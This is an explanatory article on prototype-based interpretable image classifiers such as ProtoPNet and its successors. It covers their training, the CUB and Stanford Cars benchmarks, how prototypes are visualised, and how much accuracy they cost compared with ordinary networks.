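# Prototype-based and part-based interpretable image classifiers and their accuracy cost

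## What a prototype-based image classifier is

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing parts of the image with stored examples of parts, called prototypes, and adding up the similarity scores. Researchers build these networks so that people can check the reasons for a prediction. Most are based on ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which came from a group based mainly at Duke University.

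*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, shows how the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head resembles a stored patch showing the head of another red-bellied woodpecker, with a match score of 6.499. Its wing resembles a stored wing patch, with a score of 4.392. The network multiplies each score by a weight slightly above 1, giving 7.669 points for the head and 4.950 for the wing, then adds the points from the species' other stored patches for a total of 32.736. It calculates a total for every other species in the same way. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, which the paper shows for comparison, the highest match score shown is 2.452 and the total is 16.886. The red-bellied woodpecker has the highest total of all the species, so the network classifies the photograph correctly.

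The *backbone* is an ordinary image-recognition network without its final classification layer. In ProtoPNet, it turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is called a *latent patch* and describes what the image contains around one position. The numbers are learned in training and have no individual names.

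A *prototype* is a list of numbers of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can measure the distance between the two. Training adjusts the prototypes together with the backbone. A later step, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same class, so the network can show the prototype to a person as part of a photograph, such as a wing.

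The *similarity score* rises as the distance between the prototype and the latent patch shrinks. ProtoPNet computes it at all 49 positions and keeps the highest value, so a head prototype can match a head anywhere in the image. The *class score* is the weighted sum of these similarity scores, 32.736 in the example. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, or 2,000 for 200 species, but a reader needs only the rows for two species to see why one scored higher than the other.

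### Birds and cars

The woodpecker example is *fine-grained recognition*, which means telling apart classes that look much alike. Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) note in *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization* that two classes of animal may differ by as little as the colour of a beak, while the same animal looks very different from one pose to the next. Prototypes suit tasks like this well. All birds have the same basic parts, so comparing head with head and wing with wing is at least sensible, and it resembles how a birdwatcher would justify an identification.

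The standard test is CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to filter and label them. Each photograph comes with a box drawn around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colours. ProtoPNet trains on the species labels alone, but researchers later used the part positions to check whether a supposed wing prototype really lands on wings. The catalogue of the software library TensorFlow lists 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing, so a network trains on about 30 photographs of each species.

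That is not many, and Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. Their 2011 baseline correctly identified 10.3% of the birds in uncropped photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Accuracies on CUB have since passed 80%, but much larger systems still struggle with fine distinctions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that every model it tested on CUB, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, became less accurate as the categories narrowed towards closely related species.

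Stanford Cars is the usual second test. Krause and colleagues gathered its 16,185 photographs, originally in 197 classes. The version that TensorFlow distributes has 196 classes, with 8,144 photographs for training and 8,041 for testing. A class is typically a make, model and year, such as the 2012 Tesla Model S. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* gives the 2010 BMW 3-Series and 5-Series as an example of look-alikes that the annotators had to learn to tell apart.

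Both datasets include bounding boxes, so researchers can either crop each photograph to the labelled object (*cropped images*) or leave it whole (*full images*). With a DenseNet-121 backbone, a common network from 2017, ProtoPNet classified 80.2% of cropped CUB images correctly and 74.4% of full ones. With the two other backbones that Chen and colleagues tested on both kinds of image, accuracy was 4.4 and 5.3 percentage points lower on full images. Cropping also makes the task easier than classifying photographs from a camera in a forest, because somebody has already located the bird. CUB accuracies are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of image was used.

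Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which ProtoPNet's backbones were pretrained. The network may therefore have already seen some of the test photographs. This overlap probably inflates the accuracy of prototype networks and ordinary ones alike, so it distorts the accuracies themselves more than the differences between them.

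### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

An ordinary classifier on the same backbone would also score each species, but it would have no stored wing with which to explain the score. The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes for a model not built to provide one. For images, this is often a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output.

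Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke and a co-author of ProtoPNet, made the best-known case against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She argues that if a separate explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

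Another weakness of heatmaps, in her view, is that they don't show what the network does with the region it uses. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, but someone who saw only the first might well find it convincing.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests in which heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, depended only weakly on what the network had learned and looked more like the output of a generic edge detector. It also cites work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the explanation but not the prediction.

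ProtoPNet avoids Rudin's logical objection because the similarity scores in its explanation are the numbers that decide the class. It has its own heatmaps, which mark where each prototype matched, but it pairs them with a stored example and a score in points. This doesn't guarantee that people will understand the comparison. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives three grounds on which researchers call ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the design. The third depends on what training produces, and it could be false even for a network that satisfies the other two.

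As the survey explains, a similarity score of 6.499 between two heads does not reveal whether colour, shape or texture produced it. The network compares lists of numbers while a person compares pictures, so the score may not match what the person sees as similar. This mismatch is called the *semantic gap*.

Rudin also calls it a "myth" that interpretability and accuracy must trade off. Her best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features, not from images. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. She expects more such cases because, when many different models fit the data about equally well (she calls these models the Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand.

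She is more careful about images. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains there and that interpretability is much harder to define, and argues only that *some forms* of it need not reduce accuracy. Her example is ProtoPNet, which she describes as about as accurate as the networks it derives from. Because she denies only that the trade-off is *necessary*, one network that is both accurate and understandable would be enough to support her claim. But displaying prototypes is not enough to show that a network is understandable.

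### Where the design came from

The idea behind prototype-based classifiers is older than deep learning. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence established by the early 1990s, solves a new problem by finding similar old ones. Chen and colleagues liken this approach to the way a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

Computer vision had its own version, the "bag of visual words" method, in which a program builds a vocabulary of typical image patches and describes each new picture by the patches that occur in it. A related method, BubbleBank, came closer still to ProtoPNet. As Krause and colleagues describe it, the program takes patches from training images, slides each one over part of a new image, and keeps the strongest response. These methods lacked a good way to compare patches. They relied on hand-designed features and chose the patches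 separately from training the classifier. Wah and colleagues observed that bag-of-words methods often did worse on look-alike classes, where the detail they discard matters most.

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to learn features and prototypes together. Each prototype represented a whole image. For handwritten digits, an encoder compressed each 784-pixel picture into 40 numbers. The network then measured the distance from those numbers to each of 15 prototypes and used a weighted sum of the distances to score each digit. A decoder network turned each prototype's 40 numbers back into a picture so that people could see it. Two extra terms in the training objective pulled every prototype towards some training image and every training image towards some prototype. In an experiment on cars, the decoded prototypes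 did not look like real images when these terms were left out.

The network lost very little accuracy. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. On computer-drawn cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% and the ordinary network 94.2%. Each gap is a single image, out of 10,000 test digits and 154 test cars. But these pictures were small, centred and easy to classify, so the results are weak evidence of how well the network would do on harder photographs, such as sparrows in bushes.

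The digit results also gave an early hint of the semantic gap. One of the 15 prototypes looked like a 2 when decoded, but its weights tied it more strongly to 7 and 8 than to 2. Li and colleagues gave a reasonable explanation, that the 2 resembles a 7 when its tail is hidden, but a person who saw only the picture would have guessed the prototype's role wrongly.

According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder could not produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs, so ProtoPNet does not use one. Projection ties each prototype to a real training photograph, so no image has to be generated. Each prototype also covers one patch instead of the whole image, so the network can compare a head with one photograph and a wing with another.

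### Two meanings of accuracy cost

The *accuracy cost* of a prototype network is how many percentage points lower its test accuracy is than a baseline's. Papers use two different baselines.

One is the *black-box baseline*, which has the same backbone and training but an ordinary classification layer and no prototypes. On cropped CUB images with a ResNet-34 backbone, Chen and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy for the baseline and 79.2% for ProtoPNet, a difference of 3.1 points. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet ranged from 3.5 points below the baseline to 2.9 points above it. More recently, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report in *OPAL* that their network consistently outperforms ordinary networks with the same backbones.

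The accuracy loss can also be measured against the best available model of any design. Among the strong models Chen and colleagues selected for comparison, the most accurate on full CUB images was MA-CNN, at 86.5%. It highlights parts of an image but doesn't compare them with stored examples. Single ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7%, at least 10.8 points lower. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 80.8%, 5.7 points below MA-CNN, but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

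Comparing a prototype network with its black-box baseline isolates the effect of the prototypes, which is what a researcher wants to know. Somebody choosing a classifier to use also needs a comparison with the best model available, because a network can match its baseline exactly while both are far less accurate than that model. Elhadri and colleagues, writing after six years of work on the problem, still list better predictive performance first among the directions the field should take.

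The case for these networks therefore depends on two claims that Chen and colleagues made in 2019. The first is that a prototype network loses little accuracy on fine-grained tasks. Their measurements above support this far better against the black-box baseline than against the best model on their list. The second is that people can follow the comparisons. To support this, they offered worked examples, such as the woodpecker, and the observation that the reasoning is "qualitatively similar" to a human expert's. They chose not to quantify interpretability.

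## Building and training the basic network

ProtoPNet consists of a backbone, a prototype layer that compares latent patches with prototypes, and a last layer that turns the similarity scores into class scores. Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, the second projects the prototypes, and the third adjusts the weights of the last layer.

### From photograph to class score

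Chen and colleagues added two small layers on top of the pretrained backbone to transform the list of numbers at each grid position separately. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023), these layers end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The squared distance between two latent patches of 128 numbers therefore cannot exceed 128.

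The prototype layer computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every latent patch, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. With 2,000 prototypes and 49 grid positions, that makes 98,000 distances per photograph. A question on the PyTorch forum, *Similarity or distance?*, quotes the lines of the code that do this. Instead of subtracting the lists one pair at a time, they use an identity from school algebra, in which z is a latent patch and p a prototype:

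‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖²

An ordinary convolutional layer computes the product z·p, and graphics processors do this very fast. The product measures similarity, but it appears in the code for a distance because the squared distance between z and p equals the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their product.

The layer then converts each distance into a similarity score, using the natural logarithm:

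similarity score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Chen and colleagues give no value for it in the paper, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which restates the formula, says only that it is small. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match gets the highest possible score, log(10,000), or about 9.2.

Inverting the formula gives the distance behind any published score. Chen and colleagues illustrate the layer with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, which scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of another sparrow species. The table gives the distances for these scores and for those of the red-bellied woodpecker, with ε set to 0.0001.

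| Comparison | Similarity score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 9.21 | 0 |
| Woodpecker's head, own species | 6.499 | 0.0014 |
| Woodpecker's wing, own species | 4.392 | 0.012 |
| Sparrow's head, own species | 3.954 | 0.019 |
| Woodpecker, best red-cockaded match shown | 2.452 | 0.094 |
| Sparrow's head, another species | 1.447 | 0.31 |
| Two random lists of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 21 |

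At short distances the score is close to −log d², so it rises by about 2.3 points each time the squared distance shrinks tenfold. Even the "wrong" sparrow head, at 0.31, is far closer to the photograph than a random list would be. The scores that distinguish species therefore depend on small differences among patches that are all fairly near one another, which the logarithm magnifies.

The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores and discards the position of the match. The design allows a head prototype to match a tail most strongly, or several prototypes of one species to match the same patch.

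The last layer has one weight for each pair of prototype and class. With 200 species and ten prototypes per species, that makes 400,000 weights. Each class score is a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarity scores, including those for other classes' prototypes. The sum has no constant term, so the score comes entirely from the prototypes.

### The training loss

About 30 photographs per species is too few for a network of this size. Chen and colleagues rotated, skewed, sheared, distorted and mirrored them until each species had about 1,200 images.

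In the first stage of training they held the last layer fixed. The weight between a prototype and its own class was 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other class was −0.5. The backbone and the prototypes, which start as random numbers, then changed in small steps to reduce this loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

*Cross-entropy* is the usual loss for classifiers. The network converts its class scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training photographs.

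The *cluster cost* pulls photographs towards prototypes of their own species. It is the smallest squared distance between any of a photograph's latent patches and any prototype of its own species, averaged over photographs. The *separation cost* pushes photographs away from prototypes of other species. It is the same average computed with the prototypes of other species, with a minus sign in front so that the loss falls as the distance grows.

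An earlier version of the paper sets λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a photograph has a squared distance of 0.02 to the nearest prototype of its own species and 0.31 to the nearest prototype of any other species. The two terms then contribute 0.02 − 0.031, or −0.011, to the loss. Reducing the first distance by 0.01 lowers the loss as much as increasing the second by 0.1.

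Both terms depend only on the closest pair of patch and prototype in each photograph. If one patch is close to one of the species' ten prototypes, the cluster cost is low, and only the cross-entropy then trains the other nine on that photograph. The species label is the only information about content in the loss, and no term refers to beaks, wings or even birds. Any visual feature that distinguishes the labels in the training photographs can therefore become a prototype.

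The separation cost also affects what the scores mean. *ProtoPShare* (2020), which proposes sharing prototypes between classes, points out that training pushes the prototypes of different classes apart even when they show similar things. If two species have nearly identical striped wings, the network can still lower its loss by placing those wings far from each other. A low score can therefore mean "wrong species" rather than "looks different", which is one way training introduces the semantic gap into the network. Training does not always separate similar parts, however. In Chen and colleagues' own examples, the wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher was closest to wing prototypes of two vireos and an Acadian flycatcher.

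Chen and colleagues give the weights of −0.5 a similar purpose. If a patch comes too close to a foreign prototype, the score of the correct class drops and the cross-entropy rises. A little algebra shows that these weights do less than they seem to. Let S be the sum of the similarity scores for one class's own prototypes, and T the sum for all 2,000 prototypes. The class score is

S − 0.5 × (T − S) = 1.5 × S − 0.5 × T.

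The term 0.5 × T cancels because it is the same for every class and cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Training with weights of 1 and −0.5 is therefore the same as training with weights of 1.5 and 0. The negative weights make the differences between classes 1.5 times as large as weights of 1 and 0 would, but they don't separately penalize matches to other classes' prototypes.

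In the earlier version of the paper, the first stage takes eleven epochs, or passes through the enlarged training set. For the first five, the pretrained layers stay frozen while the two added layers and the prototypes learn. This protects the pretrained features while the prototypes are still close to random. For the next five, everything learns, but the pretrained layers have a learning rate one-thirtieth that of the new layers. The final epoch uses a tenth of those rates. In *ProtoPNet*, the code released with the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues recommend using four Tesla P100 graphics cards or eight of the older K80s.

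### Projection

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not exactly match a patch in any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from a photograph of the same species. The *ProtoPNet* instructions limit this search to the original photographs, excluding the distorted copies, so a prototype for a species with 30 photographs of 49 patches each has 1,470 candidates.

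The restriction to one species is necessary because parts of different species can lie close together. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that the red body of a cardinal was near a prototype showing the body of a summer tanager. A search across all species could have assigned a picture of a tanager to a cardinal prototype.

Copying a different list into a prototype changes every similarity score that depends on it, and so may change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for a photograph that the network classified correctly before projection. It assumes the following:

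- For every prototype, the photograph's nearest latent patch before projection is still its nearest afterwards.
- Projection moves each prototype by only a fraction of its distance from that patch. The permitted fraction depends on a number δ between 0 and 1, and for prototypes of the wrong classes it is never more than about a fifth.
- Prototypes of the correct class lie within a distance of √(1 − δ) of their nearest patch.
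- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m, with weights of 1 to its own class and 0 to all others.

Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the top two class scores are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction cannot change.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25 for any δ, so with ten prototypes per class, Δ is between 6.9 and 8.1. The theorem therefore covers a prediction only if the scores of the top two classes differ by at least about 14 points. The red-bellied woodpecker would just qualify if the red-cockaded woodpecker, 15.85 points behind, were the runner-up, but most hard cases would not. In the earlier version of the paper, the network correctly identifies a Lincoln's sparrow with 22.749 points against 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow. That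 gap is 7.9 points, and the theorem requires at least 16.6 for that network, which had twelve prototypes per class. The same network also correctly identifies a common tern whose score is barely above that of the black tern. These scores come from finished networks, after projection, so they give only a rough idea of the gaps beforehand.

The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0, but the weights during projection are 1 and −0.5. The negative weights only multiply all the differences by 1.5, so the theorem still applies, though the required gap grows from about 14 points to about 21.

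However, the bound is much looser than necessary. Because the product never drops below 2, the required gap stays near 14 even if projection moves no prototype. The score formula gives a tighter limit, since a similarity score can change by at most twice the change in the logarithm of the distance. Suppose the nearest patches stay the same and projection moves every prototype by at most a tenth of its distance from the patch. Then the ten scores of the correct class fall by at most 10 × 2 × log(1.1), or 1.9 points, and those of a rival class rise by at most 10 × 2 × log(1/0.9), or 2.1 points. With weights of 1 and 0, a gap of about 4 points would be enough.

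So the theorem is correct, but it covers few of the close decisions that projection could harm, and it does not show that projection harms the others. The practical test is to measure accuracy just before and after projection.

### Refitting the last layer

The third stage leaves the backbone and the prototypes alone and adjusts only the weights of the last layer. The loss is now

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum of the absolute weights between prototypes and other classes).

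The problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions. The weights between prototypes and their own classes start at 1 and carry no penalty. The weights to other classes start at −0.5, and the penalty pushes them towards zero. Although λ is only 0.0001 in the earlier version of the paper, the penalty covers 398,000 weights, so it starts at about 20. By comparison, random guessing among 200 species gives a cross-entropy of 5.3.

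The purpose is to make the explanation readable. If the weights to other classes stayed at −0.5, the score for Lincoln's sparrow would depend on all 2,000 prototypes, and would partly reflect that the bird does not look like a Henslow's sparrow, a cardinal or a tern. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of negative reasoning. Once those weights are near zero, a reader can explain most of a class score with that class's ten prototypes.

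Removing the negative weights need not reduce accuracy. Weights of 1.5 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and −0.5, so the optimiser can bring the penalty to zero and keep every prediction the same by raising the positive weights to match. The published examples are consistent with such an increase. The woodpecker's head and wing have weights of about 1.18 and 1.13, and one of the common tern's prototypes has a weight of 1.323.

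Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive. In the original design, the penalty makes the weights to other classes small but still allows negative ones. A reader who wants the exact class score therefore has to check any weights left in the other 1,990 rows.

Chen and colleagues report that the refit, which leaves the prototypes unchanged, also improves accuracy after projection. Later implementations repeat the whole cycle. In the set-up that Moffett (2026) describes, ProtoPNet's backbone and prototypes train together for ten epochs, followed by projection, some epochs of training the last layer alone, and another round of joint training.

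### Drawing a prototype

After projection, the program knows which photograph and which grid position each prototype came from. It still has to decide which pixels to show. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) and Carmichael and colleagues describe the same procedure:

1. Compute the similarity score between the prototype and the latent patch at each of the 49 positions.
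2. Enlarge this 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph by cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 known ones. The result is the heatmap.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the heatmap and keep the pixels above it, which are the top 5%.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all of these pixels.

The program marks the matching region in a new photograph in the same way. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or roughly two and a half grid cells. The rectangle can be much larger if two distant positions have almost the same score, because the top pixels then form two separate spots and the rectangle covers both spots and everything between them.

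The procedure assumes that each latent patch describes only the matching area of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues argue that nothing in the network guarantees this. If the network swapped the rows and columns of its grid just before the prototype layer, the rectangles would move to the wrong places. The similarity scores and predictions would stay the same, because the layer takes the maximum over all positions.

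A convolutional backbone keeps its grid cells in order, so the position of a patch is less of a problem in practice than its extent. The *receptive field* of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can influence it. According to Carmichael and colleagues, it covers the entire photograph, on average, in most of the backbones used for these networks. The smallest they list, for VGG-19, covers about 70%. They consider the rectangles misleading because each shows about 5% of the photograph, while the values of the latent patch may depend on all of it. The smooth heatmap adds to the problem because it gives each of 50,176 pixels its own value, although the network computed only 49.

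Chen and colleagues support the pictures with examples. The latent patches nearest to one prototype all came from the white chests of parakeet auklets, and those nearest to another all came from the bodies of lazuli buntings. The heatmaps highlighted the same part each time. This is good evidence that some prototypes respond to a recognisable part, but weaker evidence that the pixels inside the rectangle produced the score, because the rest of the bird was also in the image and may have contributed.

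### How training goes wrong

Some prototypes show background rather than any part of a bird. Chen and colleagues found, for example, a prototype of the green foliage behind a downy woodpecker, which the network placed close to the foliage behind a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. The loss leads to such prototypes because foliage carries information about the label, since a bird in front of leaves is probably not a seabird. But many species live in woods, and Chen and colleagues accept that these prototypes sometimes cause errors. The network is most likely to rely on background when two species look almost alike but their surroundings differ, because the background is then the easier clue.

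*Pruning* removes many of these prototypes. The program finds the training patches nearest to each prototype, from any species, and deletes the prototype if too few of those patches belong to its own species. *ProtoPNet ICW1*, a later adaptation of the code by other programmers, uses the six nearest patches and a threshold of three by default. The program has to prune after projection, and it then refits the last layer again.

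The rule removes leaf prototypes because green leaves appear behind many species, so a leaf prototype's neighbours come from many classes. It checks only the neighbours' classes, not whether the prototype shows background. If one species in the training set nearly always appears over open water, the rule would keep a water prototype for that species. The rule can also delete a prototype of a real body part that several species share.

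In *ProtoMIL* (2021), which applies prototypes to microscope slides of tissue, pruning with six neighbours removed around 30% of the prototypes, usually with no noticeable loss of accuracy. On a set of colon cancer images, however, the network became significantly worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones. According to the paper, this is probably because cell nuclei of different types look very similar, so their patches lie close together after projection. In that case, the removed prototypes had mixed neighbours because the tissue looked alike, and they had been useful to the network.

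Duplicate prototypes are another common fault. If two prototypes of the same species have the same nearest training patch, projection makes them identical, as happened to two of the three strongest prototypes in the common tern example. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because two copies with a weight of 1.323 each are equivalent to one prototype with a weight of 2.646. The duplication doesn't affect the prediction, but it can mislead a person reading the explanation, because ten rows may contain fewer than ten distinct reasons and make the evidence for a species look stronger than it is.

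The loss doesn't prevent this redundancy, because the separation cost applies only to prototypes of other species and no term keeps the ten prototypes of one species apart. Elhadri and colleagues trace part of the redundancy to the fixed number of prototypes per class. Some parts distinguish a group of species from the rest but don't distinguish the species within the group, so the network has to store a separate prototype of the same part for each of them.

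Projection can also lower accuracy. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) explain that prototypes may drift away from their source photographs while the backbone trains, so that forcing them back onto real patches hurts accuracy. They describe this mainly as a problem of the early phases that settles as training continues. But it interferes with the usual rule of ending training once validation accuracy (accuracy on photographs held back from training) stops improving, because accuracy measured right after an early projection may be lower than the network will eventually reach.

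Their solution is to track validation accuracy both in the epoch just before each projection and at the projection itself. Training stops only after three projections in a row in which neither accuracy exceeds its own previous best.

The experimenter must choose this setting along with the number of prototypes, the weights of the loss terms, the learning rates for old and new layers, and the length of each phase. Moffett lists seven loss coefficients across the family of networks. Willard and colleagues call prototype networks difficult to train and highly sensitive to these choices, and suspect this has discouraged people from using them on new datasets.

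Carmichael and colleagues identify several networks inspired by ProtoPNet that leave out projection, usually on the grounds that accuracy is better without it. The prototypes in those networks remain lists of numbers that need not match any training patch. A program can still display the training patch nearest to each prototype, but the network compares new photographs with the prototype, not the patch, and the picture doesn't show how the two differ.

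## Choosing how prototypes are shaped, shared and combined

ProtoPNet compares patches by squared distance, gives every species ten prototypes of its own, and adds up their scores. Later networks changed each of these choices, usually to raise accuracy or shorten the explanation. The changes also affect what a row of the explanation means.

### Distance or angle

Geometrically, a latent patch is an arrow with a length and a direction. The distance between a patch and a prototype depends on both. *Cosine similarity* ignores length and measures only the angle, so it is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If both arrows have length 1, the identity behind ProtoPNet's distance calculation becomes

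‖z − p‖² = 2 − 2 z·p,

so the nearest patch by distance is also the nearest by angle. The scale of the scores still differs. Suppose two patches have cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.999 with a prototype. Their squared distances are 0.02 and 0.002, which ProtoPNet's logarithm would turn into scores of 3.9 and 6.2. A network that displays the cosine similarity itself would show 0.99 and 0.999, and a reader could easily take these for equally good matches.

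### TesNet's perpendicular prototypes

In *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected that ProtoPNet's distance measure implicitly assumes that the patches around a prototype follow a Gaussian distribution, which they consider wrong for complex data, and that nothing in its training keeps the prototypes of one class distinct. Their network, TesNet, gives each class ten prototype vectors of length 1 and scores a patch by its dot product with each. The patch vector keeps its own length, so the score can exceed 1, the maximum for cosine similarity. In their example, the wing of a European goldfinch scores 5.792.

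Two extra loss terms arrange the prototypes. The first adds up the squared dot products between different prototypes of the same class, and it reaches zero only when all ten are at right angles. The second concerns the ten-dimensional subspace that a class's prototypes span. It pushes the subspaces of every two classes apart, using the distance

d = (1/√2) × ‖B₁ᵀB₁ − B₂ᵀB₂‖,

where the rows of B₁ and B₂ are the prototypes of the two classes and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and √10, or about 3.2, for perpendicular ones.

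TesNet cannot fully separate its classes in this way. Its latent patches have 64 or 128 dimensions, depending on the backbone, which leaves room for at most 6 or 12 perpendicular ten-dimensional subspaces. CUB has 200 species, so their subspaces cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

The first term works better. In Wang and colleagues' supplementary material, ProtoPNet's prototypes are correlated with one another, while TesNet's are close to orthogonal. But two orthogonal prototypes could still describe the same part of a bird, one through the colour of a wing and the other through its stripes. TesNet then projects each prototype onto the training patch of its class with the largest dot product, and nothing in that step keeps the prototypes orthogonal. The reader still gets a score sheet with ten rows per species, probably with fewer repeats.

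Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a ProtoPNet example in which six of ten prototypes cover nearly identical wing patterns. To address this, they use ten attention heads, each of which produces a separate version of the grid by mixing information across positions. The first prototype of every species uses only the first head's grid, the second uses only the second head's, and so on, so two prototypes of one species never share a latent patch. However, the mixing brings in information from the whole photograph, which makes the position of a match weaker evidence of which pixels mattered.

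### Prototypes that change shape

A bird's parts change their arrangement when it turns or spreads its wings. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, therefore built each prototype from several parts that can move relative to one another, either four in a 2 by 2 layout or nine in a 3 by 3 layout. Matching works as follows:

1. The network rescales all latent patches and all parts to the same length, chosen so that a whole prototype has length 1.
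2. It places the prototype at a position on the grid. An added layer calculates from the photograph how far each part should move from its usual place.
3. The moved parts usually fall between grid cells, so the network interpolates the latent patches there.
4. It adds up the dot products between the parts and these patches. The total is the cosine similarity of the whole prototype, and each of four parts contributes at most 0.25.
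5. It repeats this at every position and keeps the highest total.

The third step needs its own formula because ordinary averaging shortens the arrows. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, ordinary averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and a length of 1.

Projection ties all parts of a prototype to the same training photograph, so a reader sees a set of boxes on that photograph and the same set, rearranged, on the new one. This shows more context than a single box, but gives the reader more to look at. Ten prototypes of four parts each make 40 pairs of boxes per species, and six prototypes of nine parts each make 54.

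Letting the parts move may add little, since a network with a ResNet-50 backbone and 2 by 2 prototypes was just as accurate when its parts could not move. The movement also depends only on the photograph and the position, so a head prototype and a tail prototype at the same position change shape in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they also saw parts match regions that did not look similar.

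### Prototypes near the class boundary

ProtoPNet's separation cost keeps the prototypes of different species apart, so they tend to represent easy, typical cases. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that bases its decisions on the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. They argue that prototypes should also lie near that boundary, and that typical ones can end up on the image background.

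ST-ProtoPNet has one backbone and two sets of prototypes, called *support prototypes* and *trivial prototypes*. For each pair of classes (19,900 pairs on CUB), a closeness loss pulls together the two support prototypes, one from each class, with the lowest dot product. Another loss pushes apart the two trivial prototypes in each pair with the highest dot product. The network projects both sets onto training patches, calculates class scores from each set and adds them.

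In the paper's examples, support prototypes mostly covered the bird, while trivial ones covered both birds and background. This makes the explanation from support prototypes more relevant but maybe not easier to follow, because a support prototype lies close to prototypes of other species and its picture probably resembles theirs. An expert might want this comparison, but a beginner could see two similar heads and not know why one scored higher.

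### Sharing prototypes between classes

Giving each species its own prototypes makes explanations long. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues measure this length with two counts. The *global size* of an explanation is the number of prototypes in the network with at least one non-zero weight. The *local size* is the number that contribute to a single prediction, either over all classes or for the predicted class alone. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the global size and the local size over all classes are both 2,000.

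ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes across classes, choosing which to merge by how they behave on the training data. Distance alone is a poor guide because the separation cost can push even similar parts apart. Merging reduced the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 400 for CUB and from 1,960 to 480 for Stanford Cars. Shared prototypes let a reader see that two species have a part in common, but because several species share one picture, the evidence for one bird may be a photograph of another.

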